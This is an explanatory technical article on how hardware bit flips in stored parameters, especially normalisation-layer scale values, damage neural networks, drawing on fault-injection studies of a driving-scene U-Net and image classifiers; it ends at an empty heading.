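# Fault sensitivity of normalisation-layer parameters to hardware bit flips in neural networks

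## Bit flips, number formats and normalisation layers

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Many of the numbers in those calculations are parameters, which are set during training and then stored in memory, each in a fixed number of bits (usually 8, 16 or 32). Hardware faults occasionally cause a bit flip, which changes a stored 0 to a 1 or a stored 1 to a 0. If this happens to a parameter, the network calculates with the altered value until the correct one is written back.

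Most bit flips make no visible difference to a network's output, but a few ruin it. Normalisation layers, which keep the values passing through a network within a steady range, hold a very small share of its parameters. Yet Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2024), in *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, found that the scale parameters of these layers were the most sensitive in a network that labels road scenes pixel by pixel. Other experiments have found that flips in normalisation parameters do almost no harm. Much of the disagreement comes from how computers store numbers and how normalisation layers use their stored parameters.

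### What flips a bit

The best-known cause of bit flips is a particle strike. As Yan, Shi and colleagues (2019) describe in *When Single Event Upset Meets Deep Neural Networks*, an energetic particle passing through a transistor's silicon frees electric charge along its path. The charge collects at one terminal, and if enough of it gathers, the memory cell changes state. Engineers call this a single-event upset. The stored value is wrong, but the cell is undamaged and will hold the next value correctly. At ground level, the particles responsible are mainly alpha particles from radioactive traces in the chip's packaging and neutrons from cosmic rays. Manufacturers can reduce the alpha particles by buying cleaner packaging, but neutrons are much harder to keep out.

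The problem is worse at flying altitude. Astronomy's *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?* recounts that a JetBlue flight from Cancun to New Jersey suddenly lost height on 30 October 2025 and passengers were hurt. According to *single event upset*, from the Belgian solar data centre SIDC, investigators ruled out every explanation except a radiation-induced upset in the aircraft's electronics, and Airbus required software changes on the affected aircraft. The case involved a flight-control computer, not a neural network, and the attribution rests on elimination because an upset leaves no broken part to find.

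Besides radiation, bit flips can come from memory cells that lose their contents over time and from cells that malfunction because a designer has lowered the supply voltage to save power, according to *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory* (Mubarik, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a study from the chipmaker AMD. In DRAM, the main memory of most computers, heavy use of one row of cells can also disturb neighbouring rows, an effect called RowHammer. Error-correcting memory repairs many of these faults before a program reads the data, but not every device has it.

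How often does this happen? Yan and colleagues take from earlier work a rate of 1.33 × 10⁻²⁴ flips per bit per nanosecond for SRAM, the fast memory on a processor chip, under ground-level neutrons. A network with 10 million 32-bit parameters occupies 320 million bits, and a 30-day month lasts about 2.6 × 10¹⁵ nanoseconds. Multiplied out, that is roughly 1.1 expected flips a month, or a two-in-three chance of at least one. (Yan and colleagues put the chance at 10%, and Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues repeat the figure, but it is well below what the rate implies.)

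### Imitating faults in software

Some groups cause bit flips by putting chips in a neutron beam. Most researchers flip the bits in software, which is cheaper and lets them know exactly which bit changed. This is called fault injection. In *The Impact of Faults on DNNs*, Malekzadeh, Rohbani and colleagues apply a typical procedure to LeNet5, a small network that reads handwritten digits. Their program copies the network, chooses a layer and inverts one random bit of a random 32-bit parameter in that layer. It then runs the test images through the damaged copy and records the accuracy. They repeated this 100 times for most experiments and up to 2,000 times for some.

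A large network has far too many bits to try them all, so the number of repetitions matters. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues use a formula from sampling theory:

n = N / (1 + e²(N − 1) / (t² p(1 − p)))

Here N is the number of possible flips in a layer, e is the margin of error, t is 1.96 for 95% confidence, and p is a guess at how often a flip causes a failure (0.5 is the most cautious). With a margin of 2.5%, the required sample levels off at about 1,537 flips as layers get larger. The researchers injected 1,550 into each layer. A set of 32 parameters with 32 bits each has only 1,024 possible flips, so 615 would be enough.

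Experiments usually flip one bit in one stored parameter and assume the arithmetic is otherwise correct. A real particle strike can flip bits in several neighbouring memory cells at once. Mubarik and colleagues flipped two and three adjacent bits and found that the highest flipped bit largely determined the damage, so the single-bit assumption is less restrictive than it looks.

### What a flip does to a floating-point number

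Floating point is scientific notation in binary. A sign bit s, an exponent field E and a mantissa m together encode

value = (−1)^s × 1.m × 2^(E − bias)

The sign bit makes the number positive or negative, the exponent sets its order of magnitude, and the mantissa supplies the digits after an implicit leading 1. The bias, a constant that lets an unsigned exponent field express negative exponents, equals 2^(e−1) − 1 for a field of e bits. FP32, the 32-bit format, has 8 exponent bits, 23 mantissa bits and a bias of 127. FP16 has 5 exponent bits, 10 mantissa bits and a bias of 15. BF16 is FP32 with the last 16 mantissa bits cut off, so it keeps the 8 exponent bits and the bias of 127.

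A weight of 0.02, which is an ordinary size, equals 1.28 × 2⁻⁶, so its FP32 exponent field holds 121 (01111001 in binary). Malekzadeh and colleagues found the same exponent field in most of LeNet5's weights. Flipping the field's top bit changes it to 11111001, or 249. This raises the exponent from −6 to 122 and the weight from 0.02 to 6.8 × 10³⁶.

The formula does not apply when the exponent field is all zeros or all ones. *A Power-Efficient Hardware Implementation of L-Mul* (2024), a paper on low-energy multiplication, explains that an all-zeros field removes the implied leading 1, which allows the format to represent zero and extremely small numbers. When the field is all ones, the value is infinity if the mantissa is zero and NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined operation) otherwise. Together, the formula and these two exceptions determine the effect of flipping the top exponent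 bit of any value.

| Stored value | FP32, bit 30 flipped | FP16, bit 14 flipped | BF16, bit 14 flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 6.8 × 10³⁶ | 1,311 | 6.8 × 10³⁶ |
| 1.0 | infinity | infinity | infinity |
| 1.3 | NaN | NaN | NaN |
| 2.5 | 2.9 × 10⁻³⁹ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 × 10⁻³⁹ |

The two middle rows follow from how these formats store numbers from 1 up to, but not including, 2. These numbers have a true exponent of 0, so their exponent field equals the bias, which in binary is a 0 followed by all ones (01111111 in FP32 and BF16, 01111 in FP16). Flipping the leading 0 makes the field all ones, a pattern reserved for infinity and NaN. The mantissa of 1.0 is all zeros, so 1.0 becomes infinity, while every other number in the range becomes NaN. Negative numbers of the same magnitude behave the same way, except that −1.0 becomes negative infinity.

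For numbers below 1, the top exponent bit is 0, and flipping it multiplies the number by 2¹²⁸ in FP32 and BF16 or by 65,536 in FP16. In FP32, 0.99 becomes 3.37 × 10³⁸, which is so close to the format's maximum that even a small further increase will make it overflow. Zero is an exception and becomes exactly 2. For numbers from 2 upwards, the top bit is 1, and flipping it shrinks the number to nearly zero.

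The other 31 bits do much less to a number such as 1.3. Its lower exponent bits are all ones, so flipping any of them makes it smaller. A mantissa flip changes it by at most half its value, and a sign flip makes it negative.

When Malekzadeh and colleagues flipped each bit of a LeNet5 weight in turn, flipping bit 30 reduced accuracy from 99% to about 10%, the level expected from guessing among ten digits, while flipping the other bits had little effect. In narrower formats, flips in lower exponent bits can also do serious damage. Mubarik and colleagues flipped one chosen bit position in 1% of the targeted FP16 values inside Llama-3 8B, a language model, and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Perplexity was 6.64 without flips, 7.01 with flips in bit 11, and 98.6 with flips in bit 12, although flipping bit 12 changes an ordinary value only by a factor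 of 16. The flips affected many intermediate results of the calculation at once, so the experiment provides evidence about bit positions but little about any single stored parameter.

### Eight-bit formats

The rule for values between 1 and 2 depends on the usual encoding of infinity and NaN, which one popular format drops. In *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning*, Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues (2022) proposed two 8-bit layouts. E5M2, with 5 exponent bits and 2 mantissa bits, keeps the usual encoding, so the rule holds. E4M3, the layout they recommend for weights, has no infinity and only one NaN pattern for each sign. It uses the freed patterns for ordinary numbers, up to a maximum of 448.

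In E4M3 the bias is 7, so 1.0 has the exponent field 0111. Flipping the top bit changes the field to 1111, which is a valid exponent of 8 in this format, so the value becomes 256. Of the eight E4M3 numbers from 1 up to but not including 2, seven become finite values between 256 and 448, and only 1.875 becomes NaN. This failure is much milder at the moment of the flip, but a later step may undo the advantage. If a calculation with the faulty number produces a result above 448 that must be converted back to E4M3, the outcome depends on the implementation. *Golden Ruler* (2026), a catalogue of exact test values for such formats, documents that one convention converts an input of 1,000 to 448 while another converts it to NaN. The relevant standard permits both conventions.

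Integers have no exponent. An 8-bit integer format stores a whole number q between −128 and 127, and the parameter's value is Δq, where Δ is a step size that many parameters share. When bit k is set, it adds 2^k to q, except that the top bit adds −128. Flipping bit k therefore changes the parameter's value by 2^k × Δ in magnitude, so a single flip can change it by at most 128Δ.

A common way to choose Δ is to make the largest magnitude in the group just fit. LeNet5's weights lie within ±0.6, which would give a Δ of about 0.0047, and the worst possible flip would then move a weight by about 0.6. That is a large error for one weight, but far smaller than 10³⁶. Δ itself becomes the weak spot, because it is usually kept in a wider floating-point format and a flip there rescales every parameter that depends on it.

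### What normalisation layers store

Wu and He (2018), in *Group Normalization*, write several kinds of normalisation as one calculation in two steps:

x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

y = γx̂ + β

The input x is one value inside the network. μ and σ² are the mean and variance of a set of values that includes x, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The scale parameter γ and the shift parameter β are learned. The kinds of normalisation layer differ in which set of values they use to compute μ and σ².

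An image network organises its intermediate values into channels, each a grid that records where in the image some feature appears. Batch normalisation pools all the values of one channel, across every position and every image in the batch. Layer normalisation pools all the channels of a single example. Group normalisation pools a group of channels from a single example (Wu and He use 32 groups by default). In a language model, layer normalisation works on the list of features that represents one token (a word or piece of a word).

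RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, introduced as a cheaper alternative to layer normalisation, skips the mean and has no β. In the form that PyTorch's *RMSNorm* documentation gives, with n features,

yᵢ = γᵢxᵢ / √(ε + (1/n) Σ xⱼ²)

A batch normalisation layer keeps running estimates of the mean and variance during training and reuses them afterwards, according to the documentation of PyTorch, a widely used software library. It reuses them because a network in use may receive one image at a time, and its output for an image should not depend on which other images arrive with it. The other kinds of normalisation layer compute their statistics afresh from each input.

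| Layer | Numbers in memory | Computed from each input in use |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | γ, β, running mean and running variance per channel | nothing |
| Group normalisation | γ and β per channel | mean and variance per group |
| Layer normalisation | γ and β per feature | mean and variance |
| RMSNorm | γ per feature | root mean square |

Once its statistics are fixed, batch normalisation multiplies each channel by one constant and adds another. Engineers often fold these operations into the preceding convolution, which produces the channels, and γ is then no longer stored as a separate number.

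Training usually starts with every γ at 1 and every β at 0, so the layer at first only normalises its input. Wu and He, for example, instead start γ at 0 in the last normalisation layer of each residual block, a group of layers whose output the network adds to the block's input, so that the block at first passes its input through unchanged. Training then moves all these values, sometimes a long way. But a γ that starts at 1 is on the edge of the range where one flip gives infinity or NaN, and a small upward drift puts it inside. Weights tend to cluster around 0, where the same flip gives a huge but finite number. A γ that ends up above 2 is in much less danger, because the flip takes it to nearly zero and leaves the channel with only its β.

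Bit flips in the running variance affect the output differently from flips in the other parameters because the layer divides by the square root of the variance. If the variance jumps to 10³⁶, the channel's output shrinks to β. If its sign bit flips, the layer takes the square root of a negative number and returns NaN.

### How far one parameter reaches

A convolution computes each output value as a sum. With a 3 × 3 filter and 256 input channels, the sum has 2,304 terms. Doubling one weight changes only one of those terms, but γ multiplies the normalised total, so doubling γ doubles the normalised signal at every position in the channel. In a language model, one γ likewise multiplies the same feature for every token.

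This difference in reach matters more when the change is moderate than when it is extreme. A convolution reuses each weight at every position, so a weight of 10³⁶ will swamp the other 2,303 terms wherever its input is not zero, and the channel is lost just as surely. The kind of faulty value also matters. Many networks use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues point out that a faulty weight does no harm while its input is zero. This does not hold if the weight is infinite or NaN, because multiplying either by zero gives NaN.

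Layer normalisation and RMSNorm divide by statistics computed from the current input, which limits how large a finite error from an earlier layer can be in the output. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that the output of RMSNorm always lies on an ellipsoid whose shape depends on γ alone. A bit flip in γ changes this ellipsoid, and the layer cannot correct the error because it multiplies by γ after the division. At inference, batch normalisation does not limit even errors from earlier layers, because its statistics are constants.

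### Sensitivity and exposure

The discussion so far concerns sensitivity, which is the harm a flip does once it lands on a particular parameter. Exposure is the chance that a random flip lands in a given parameter group, and it depends on how many bits the group occupies. A group's contribution to the overall failure rate is its sensitivity multiplied by its exposure.

The convolution above, if it also has 256 output channels, holds 589,824 weights. The normalisation layer after it holds 256 scale parameters (γ), one for every 2,304 weights. Even if a flip in a γ were ten times as likely to ruin the output as a flip in a weight, the weights would still cause about 230 times as many failures. Exposure depends on the number of bits, so if the weights shrink to 8 bits and γ stays at 32, the ratio of weight bits to γ bits falls from 2,304 to 576. A designer may still want to protect γ, because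 its 256 values take up only one kilobyte and protecting them adds little overhead.

Some measures deliberately leave out exposure. Yan and colleagues, who had safety-critical systems in mind, score a network by its worst single bit flip. For ResNet56, an image classifier, the worst flip of a top exponent bit reduced accuracy by 70.19 percentage points in every part of the network they examined. Because the worst case was equally severe in each part, this score cannot rank one part above another.

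Exposure also affects what an experiment can detect. If a researcher spreads 1,550 flips evenly over that convolution and its scale parameters, fewer than one on average will hit a γ, and hitting the top exponent bit of a γ takes about 74,000 flips on average. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each set of parameters its own 1,550 flips, so a few dozen scale parameters received as many flips as the largest convolution.

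## A 32-bit segmentation network in which the scale parameters were the most sensitive

Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues tested a U-Net, a common network design for segmentation, which means assigning a class to every pixel of an image. The first half of the network, the encoder, shrinks the image in stages while increasing the number of channels. The second half, the decoder, enlarges the result back to full size. Skip connections copy the output of each encoder stage directly to the decoder stage of the same size, so fine detail does not have to pass through the base, the middle stage, where the image is smallest.

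The images are driving scenes from the HSI-Drive v2.0 dataset. The camera records 25 bands of red and near-infrared light instead of the usual three colours, according to *Challenges in Hyperspectral Imaging for Autonomous Driving* (2026). The network labels each pixel as road, road marking, vegetation, sky or other. Its output layer has a sixth class, which the network never predicted on the test images. It has 31.14 million parameters in FP32. Without faults, its intersection over union (the overlap between the predicted and true regions, divided by their combined area) is 94.67%.

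The researchers divided the parameters into 100 sets, with separate sets for the weights and biases of each convolution and for the γ and β of each of the 22 batch normalisation layers. (A bias is a learned number that a convolution adds to its output, much as a normalisation layer adds β.) They left out the running statistics, so the experiment provides no evidence about them. In a pilot run, they injected 150 flips per set across all 32 bit positions and found that only flips in bits 20 to 31 changed the output noticeably. In the main experiment, they injected 1,550 flips per set into those 12 positions, one at a time, for a total of 155,000.

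After each flip, the damaged network labelled ten test images that cover a range of driving conditions. The researchers compared its labels with those of the undamaged network, not with the true labels, and counted every pixel whose class had changed. The companion paper *Designing DNNs for a trade-off between robustness and processing performance* (Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe, 2024) defines an error rate of 100% to mean that a flip changed the class of every pixel.

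### Why 1,550 flips per set

The number comes from the formula given earlier. That formula takes the usual margin of error for a percentage, e = t√(p(1 − p)/n) in the same symbols, and adds a correction for small sets, where the sample is a large share of all possible flips.

Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues point out in *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections* that the formula only works if every flip in the sampled group has the same chance of causing a failure. Flips in bit 30 and bit 20 have different chances. To measure how much this matters, they simulated all 17,174,144 possible permanent single-bit faults in the weights of ResNet-20, an image classifier, which took 37 days. They then compared samples of different sizes with the complete result. A sample sized for the whole network was too small to describe individual layers, with an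 average error margin per layer of 1.57% against a target of 1%. Sizing the sample separately for each layer reduced the margin to 0.19%, but they warn that even such a sample cannot show which bits within a layer are the most vulnerable. In *A Fast Reliability Analysis of Image Segmentation Neural Networks*, Gavarini, Ruospo and Sanchez (2023) had a similar problem with a U-Net when a badly specified sample missed some of the critical parts.

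By this standard, the comparison between parameter sets in the driving network is sound, and the comparison between bits is weaker. If the 1,550 flips were spread evenly, each bit position received about 129, which widens the margin from 2.5 to as much as 8.6 percentage points. That is good enough to identify bit 30, whose error rates stand far above the rest, but small peaks at other bits deserve some caution. (The outcome here is a share of pixels rather than a yes or no. This does no harm to the calculation, because a quantity between 0 and 1 never varies more than a yes-or-no outcome with the same average.)

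### What happens after a flip in γ

γ was the most sensitive type of parameter in the network. The layer widths imply that there are about 6,000 scale parameters, or roughly one parameter in 5,000. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues trace their sensitivity to the values they hold and to their place in the calculation, where each one multiplies a whole normalised channel. Before pruning, every γ in the network lay between 0.1 and 2, the range in which a flip of bit 30 gives NaN, infinity or an enormous number.

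A γ above 1 becomes NaN, and so does the entire channel it multiplies. The next convolution sums over all its input channels, so every channel is NaN one layer later. At the output, all six class scores of every pixel are NaN, and software that looks for the highest score then typically returns the first class in the list. This network otherwise never predicts that class, which would explain how a single flip can change every pixel.

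A γ of exactly 1 becomes infinity, with almost the same result, except that a negative weight in the next convolution can turn infinity into negative infinity, which ReLU then replaces with zero.

A γ below 1 stays finite. For example, 0.1 becomes 3.4 × 10³⁷, a tenth of the largest number FP32 can hold. The researchers argue that dividing by the stored standard deviation, which is usually much smaller than 1, then makes the result overflow to infinity. Whether this happens in the same layer depends on the order of the operations. If the software divides γ by the standard deviation first, any standard deviation below 0.1 causes overflow. If it normalises the input first, the normalised value is usually around 1 in size, and the product may stay finite in that layer. But the next convolution adds up many such terms, and the next normalisation layer divides again. The normalisation layers in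 this network always widened the range of the values, so a number this close to the limit is unlikely to stay below it for long.

A rough estimate suggests that, across the whole network, NaN causes less of the damage than huge finite numbers do. *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection* (Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe, 2025), a follow-up on the same network, reports that flips of bit 30 changed 35.45% of pixels on average, and that 8.12% of the parameter values lay between 1 and 2, the range in which such a flip produces NaN. (Both figures must be averages over parameter sets, since far fewer than 8% of the 31 million individual parameters are that large.) Even if every flip in that range changed every pixel, those flips would account for less than a quarter of the damage. γ stands out because values between 1 and 2 are common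 in γ and rare in almost all the other parameters.

The researchers also trained versions of the network with bounded activation functions, which cap huge numbers before they spread. With one of these, sigmoid, the two figures were much closer together, at 17.85% and 14.48%, and γ was still the most sensitive type of parameter. One would expect this if NaN causes most of the damage that capping cannot prevent.

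### Why the sign of β and of a bias matters

ReLU sets negative values to zero, which happens to protect the network against some faults. If β is −0.2, flipping bit 30 turns it into −6.8 × 10³⁷. The layer adds this to every position in the channel, and ReLU then sets the whole channel to zero. The network loses one channel, often with little effect on its output. If β is +0.2, the same flip fills the channel with values of about 6.8 × 10³⁷, which ReLU passes on unchanged.

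A flip in a convolution's bias works the same way. The normalisation layer divides by a positive number and multiplies by a positive γ, so a hugely negative value is still negative when it reaches ReLU. (The stored mean is a constant, so subtracting it does not cancel the error.)

ReLU offers no such protection against NaN. NaN is not less than zero, so a rule that replaces values below zero leaves it in place.

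If this explanation is right, layers with more positive values should have higher error rates. The researchers counted the positive values in each layer, and the table shows the summed counts for the eight layers on either side of the base.

| Positive values | Encoder, unpruned | Decoder, unpruned | Encoder, pruned | Decoder, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β | 62 of 960 (6%) | 460 of 960 (48%) | 59 of 410 (14%) | 229 of 290 (79%) |
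| Convolution biases | 164 of 960 (17%) | 419 of 960 (44%) | 119 of 410 (29%) | 193 of 290 (67%) |

Biases in the decoder caused more errors than biases in the encoder. For β, the error rate at bit 30 rose and fell from layer to layer along with the share of positive values. The researchers call the match in the pruned network almost perfect, although they judge it from plotted curves and give no correlation coefficient. Distance from the output cannot explain these changes between layers, even though the layers closest to the output are all in the decoder. In the last three normalisation layers of the unpruned network, the share of positive β goes from 56% to 16% to 100%, and distance would not produce such jumps.

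The match is imperfect partly because ReLU doesn't always protect the network. A hugely negative β can zero out a channel that the network needs, while a hugely positive one does less harm if the next convolution multiplies it by a zero or negative weight.

The output layer allows a more exact check because no ReLU follows it. It has six biases, one per class, all smaller than 1 in magnitude. If bit 30 flips in a positive bias, that class wins at every pixel, so the error rate equals the share of pixels previously assigned to other classes. If it flips in a negative bias, the class never wins, so the error rate equals the share of pixels previously assigned to that class. For example, the class with a bias of 0.109 normally covers 16.27% of pixels, so the flip changes the other 83.73%. The class with a bias of −0.171 normally covers 7.47%, and the flip changes only those pixels.

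The predicted error rate, averaged over the six biases, was 37.29%, and the measured rate was 34%. With about 129 flips, chance could easily produce this gap. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues repeated the check in 2025 on the two versions with bounded activation functions. The predicted rate was 66.66% for the first and 51.57% for the second, compared with measured rates of 70% and 53%.

γ has no harmless sign in this sense. Every γ in the network is positive, but it multiplies a normalised value that is positive at some positions and negative at others. When γ becomes huge, ReLU clears the negative positions and lets the enormous numbers at the positive ones through.

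### Convolution weights and the lower exponent bits

A convolution weight usually multiplies the output of an earlier ReLU, which is never negative, so a flip of bit 30 in a negative weight tends to end in a zero, as with a negative bias. Only the positive weights are dangerous. Weights in the encoder were more sensitive than weights in the decoder. An error that starts early can reach the output through both the skip connections and the base, and on the longer route it passes through more normalisation layers, each of which widens the range of values. The first five convolutions also have larger weights than the rest of the encoder, so flips there leave less room before overflow, and they caused more errors.

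For biases, lower exponent bits can matter too. In the output layer of the pruned network, flipping bit 25 raises one bias from 0.1 to 1.7. The flip changes the only 0 among the seven lower exponent bits to 1, which always moves a number from below 1 to between 1 and 2.

A parameter's stored value determines how far a bit flip moves it, but whether the jump does harm depends on the size of the values around it. In one decoder convolution of the pruned network, flipping bit 27 raised 4 of the 26 biases from about 0.00002 to between 1 and 2, and the error rate peaked clearly at that bit. In another, 10 of 26 biases could make the same jump, yet the flips caused no more errors. The ordinary values in that second layer ranged from about −9 to 7, compared with −3.4 to 4.9 in the first, so an extra 1 or 2 made less difference.

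### Layers that barely affect the output

The difference between a NaN and a very large number is clearest in the base of the U-Net. Several parameter sets there produced errors, even though the convolution weights are so small that the base contributes almost nothing to the labels. The researchers reasoned that, with such small weights, the effect of even the worst flip in one of the base's biases should fade before it reached the output.

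The errors from the base were caused by γ. Some of the base's scale parameters are very close to 1, probably because they were initialised to 1 and training hardly changed them. Flipping bit 30 turns those slightly above 1 into NaN. The tiny weights in the next layer can reduce a huge number to almost nothing, but they cannot reduce a NaN. When the researchers folded the normalisation layers into the convolutions, the errors from the base disappeared.

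One result fits this account less well. While testing a protection method, the researchers flipped bit 30 in unprotected parameters just above 1 or just below 2. This changed every pixel in the pruned network but only 7.76% on average in the unpruned one. A NaN that spread to the whole output would have changed all of them. The paper does not explain the difference. Either some of the NaNs never reached the output or the test included other values.

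### The seventh normalisation layer

All of this is compatible with the simpler explanation that γ is sensitive because it scales an entire channel, so any error in it is bound to be serious. The pruned network provides a test of this explanation because its seventh normalisation layer, unlike the others, has some γ values between 2 and 3. At 2, the exponent field changes from 01111111 to 10000000, which reverses the effect of a flip in each of the upper exponent bits.

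| Flipped bit | A γ of 1.5 becomes | A γ of 2.5 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | NaN | 2.9 × 10⁻³⁹ |
| 29 | 8.1 × 10⁻²⁰ | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| 28 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.1 × 10¹⁰ |
| 27 | 0.000023 | 163,840 |
| 26 | 0.0059 | 640 |

Errors in this layer were clearly lower at bit 30 than in the other layers, and higher at bits 26 to 29. Reach alone can't explain this, because it would make bit 30 as harmful here as elsewhere. Reach still matters, since multiplying a whole channel by several hundred disturbs everything after it, but the value of γ determines which bits are dangerous.

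This is a single layer, only some of its values are above 2, and nobody designed it as an experiment, so other peculiarities of the layer may have contributed. Still, it would be an odd coincidence if they lowered the errors at one bit and raised them at exactly the four bits where errors should rise according to the arithmetic.

Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence in *TreeFI* that the effect of a bit flip depends on the number's original value. They made 65,536 flips at bit 30 and another 65,536 at bit 27 in one layer of ResNet8, a small image classifier. For each bit, accuracy fell sharply when the original number lay in some ranges and hardly changed when it lay in others. Those flips hit activations, the intermediate results of the calculation, but they found the same dependence for weights.

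### What pruning changes

The researchers pruned the network by removing the filters that contributed least (a filter is the group of weights that produces one channel) and retraining what was left. This cut the network from 31.14 million parameters to 0.31 million, while its overlap with the true labels fell only from 94.67% to 94.48%.

The parameters that remain after pruning are more sensitive. In the 2025 follow-up, Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues report that the mean error rate rose from 4.21% to 6.16% after pruning, and the rate for bit 30 alone from 35.45% to 50.95%. γ was the most sensitive parameter type before and after pruning.

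The main reason is that the unpruned network contains many filters with very small weights, where a flip has little effect. Pruning removes these filters and keeps the important ones. The four encoder convolutions that lost the largest share of their filters also had the largest increases in error rate. Pruning also removes channels with values near 0, so a larger share of the remaining values are in the risky range. The share between 1 and 2 rose from 8.12% to 12.69%. As the earlier table shows, a larger share of the remaining β and bias values are also positive.

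Pruning also reduces exposure, and by much more. The parameters take up 1.24 MB instead of 118.77 MB, so at a given rate of flips per bit, the pruned network receives about one flip for every 96 in the original. A random flip would have to do more than about 96 times as much harm in the pruned network for pruning to make failures more frequent. The mean error rates don't suggest a difference that large, but they are inconclusive because they weight every parameter set equally. Most of the unpruned network's parameters are in the base, where flips are mostly harmless, so a random flip in that network does less harm than its 4.21% average implies.

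### How far the result carries over

The two follow-ups again found γ to be the most sensitive type of parameter, but they are weak confirmation because the same three researchers used the same architecture and dataset. The ReLU network in both papers is also the one from the original study, and only the networks with bounded activation functions were newly trained.

Work by other groups mostly addresses parts of the explanation. Ahmadilivani, Roots and colleagues (2026) found in *Uncovering the Limits of ECCs in Vision Transformers* that the top exponent bit was by far the most critical in a small vision transformer with FP16 parameters. They also flipped bits in the normalisation parameters, but do not report those results separately. *Zero Memory Overhead Approach for Protecting Vision Transformer Parameters* (2025) describes tests on similar networks that deliberately did not flip bit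 30, to avoid NaN and infinity. Such tests cannot show whether γ is unusually sensitive, because they exclude the flip that causes that sensitivity.

*Fault injection analysis of Real NVP normalising flow model* (2025) reports that in a network that detects anomalies on satellites, flips from 0 to 1 did more damage than flips from 1 to 0, as in the U-Net. Flips in the satellite network's biases did little damage, unlike flips in the biases of the U-Net's decoder.

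*Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) reports that layer normalisation was comparatively robust in several language models. This finding and the segmentation result can both be true, because the language-model experiments injected faults into the instructions that a graphics processor was executing, not into stored parameters. Such a fault can corrupt a result inside a normalisation layer without changing γ.

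Like most such experiments, the original study flipped single bits in software, which leaves out faults in the arithmetic and faults that corrupt many values at once. *Transient Fault Tolerant Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2024) instead uses fault models derived from physical experiments for the same task.

One weakness of the error measure is that it counts every changed pixel equally, whether the pixel is at the edge of a tree or in the middle of the road. Turco, Fezza and colleagues (2025), in *APSS Metrics for Fault Detection*, note that researchers have no agreed definition of a critical fault in segmentation. Under one earlier scheme, a fault is tolerable if it changes less than 1% of pixels and no class appears or vanishes. Under another, a fault is critical only if the overlap with the correct regions drops by more than 10%. The choice of definition makes no difference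 for a NaN that reaches the whole output, but it could change the ranking among milder faults, such as flips in the lower exponent bits of a bias.

The architecture is a bigger source of uncertainty. *RAPID-DNN* (2026) compares five convolutional networks and finds that the most vulnerable layers are in different places in each. The contrast between encoder and decoder in the U-Net depends heavily on its skip connections, so there is little reason to expect the same contrast in a network without them.

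Even the gap between γ and ordinary weights may be specific to this network. Turco and colleagues flipped the most significant bit (presumably of the exponent) in randomly chosen weights of Fast-SCNN, a segmentation network for street scenes. They judged 68,001 of the resulting images by hand and rated 88.10% of them as critical failures. In 43.07% of the images, the network had given every pixel the same class. These figures are not directly comparable with the U-Net's error rates, because the study simulated permanent faults and used its own definition of a failure. But if flips in ordinary weights are already this destructive, flips in γ can hardly be much worse.

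## Image classifiers in which normalisation parameters looked harmless

*Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) reported that the parameters of batch normalisation layers were resilient to bit flips. Five years later, the U-Net experiment found that γ was the most sensitive type of parameter. These results conflict much less than they appear to, because the only normalisation parameters that *Terminal Brain Damage* names are the running mean and running variance, which the U-Net experiment left out.

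Hong and colleagues approached the question from computer security and wanted to know the most damage a single bit flip could do. Earlier work had mostly measured the average effect of many random errors and found it small. In one experiment that Hong and colleagues cite, random errors in 2,600 of a network's 2.5 million parameters reduced accuracy by no more than 5%. Researchers have since seen large drops in accuracy in real hardware. The University of Toronto's *U of T researchers find GPU vulnerability with catastrophic effects* describes a fall from 80% to 0.1% after bit flips in a graphics card's memory.

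### What counted as a vulnerable parameter

The researchers measured the damage from each flip as a relative accuracy drop:

RAD = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

A parameter counted as vulnerable if it had at least one bit whose flip caused a relative accuracy drop (RAD) above 0.1. In a network with 80% accuracy, for example, that flip would have to bring accuracy below 72%.

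The researchers tested 19 image classifiers on three datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). Only the MNIST networks were small enough to test by flipping every bit. Doing this for VGG16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, would have taken about 942 days, so they ran only partial tests on the larger networks.

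| Dataset | Networks | Bits flipped | Parameters tested | Vulnerable parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8 | all 32 | all | 45–51%, but 99% in one network |
| CIFAR10 | 6 | the 8 exponent bits | all | 41–47% |
| ImageNet | 5 | bit 30 only | 20,000 at random, five times | 41–49% |

These are percentages of parameters, not bits. In VGG16, 42.1% of the sampled parameters were vulnerable. If bit 30 is the only dangerous one of the 32 bits in each vulnerable parameter, a random flip has a 1.3% chance of doing serious damage.

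Every network had at least one bit whose flip removed 93% or more of its accuracy, according to Hong and colleagues' slides for the paper. Hong (2020) points out in *Achilles Bits in Deep Neural Networks* that the worst of these results are far below random guessing.

The largest accuracy drops on MNIST were 98% or 99%, which is odd because a network that always gives the same answer is still right about one time in ten, a drop of about 90%. The test program may have marked an image as wrong whenever the network's scores were NaN, whatever the correct class, but this is a guess, since the researchers never mention how it handled NaN. Whether the program marked NaN scores as wrong or treated them as one fixed answer, a network whose scores are all NaN would lose far more than 10% of its accuracy, so the parameter responsible would count as vulnerable unless the program discarded the run.

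### Upward jumps in weights

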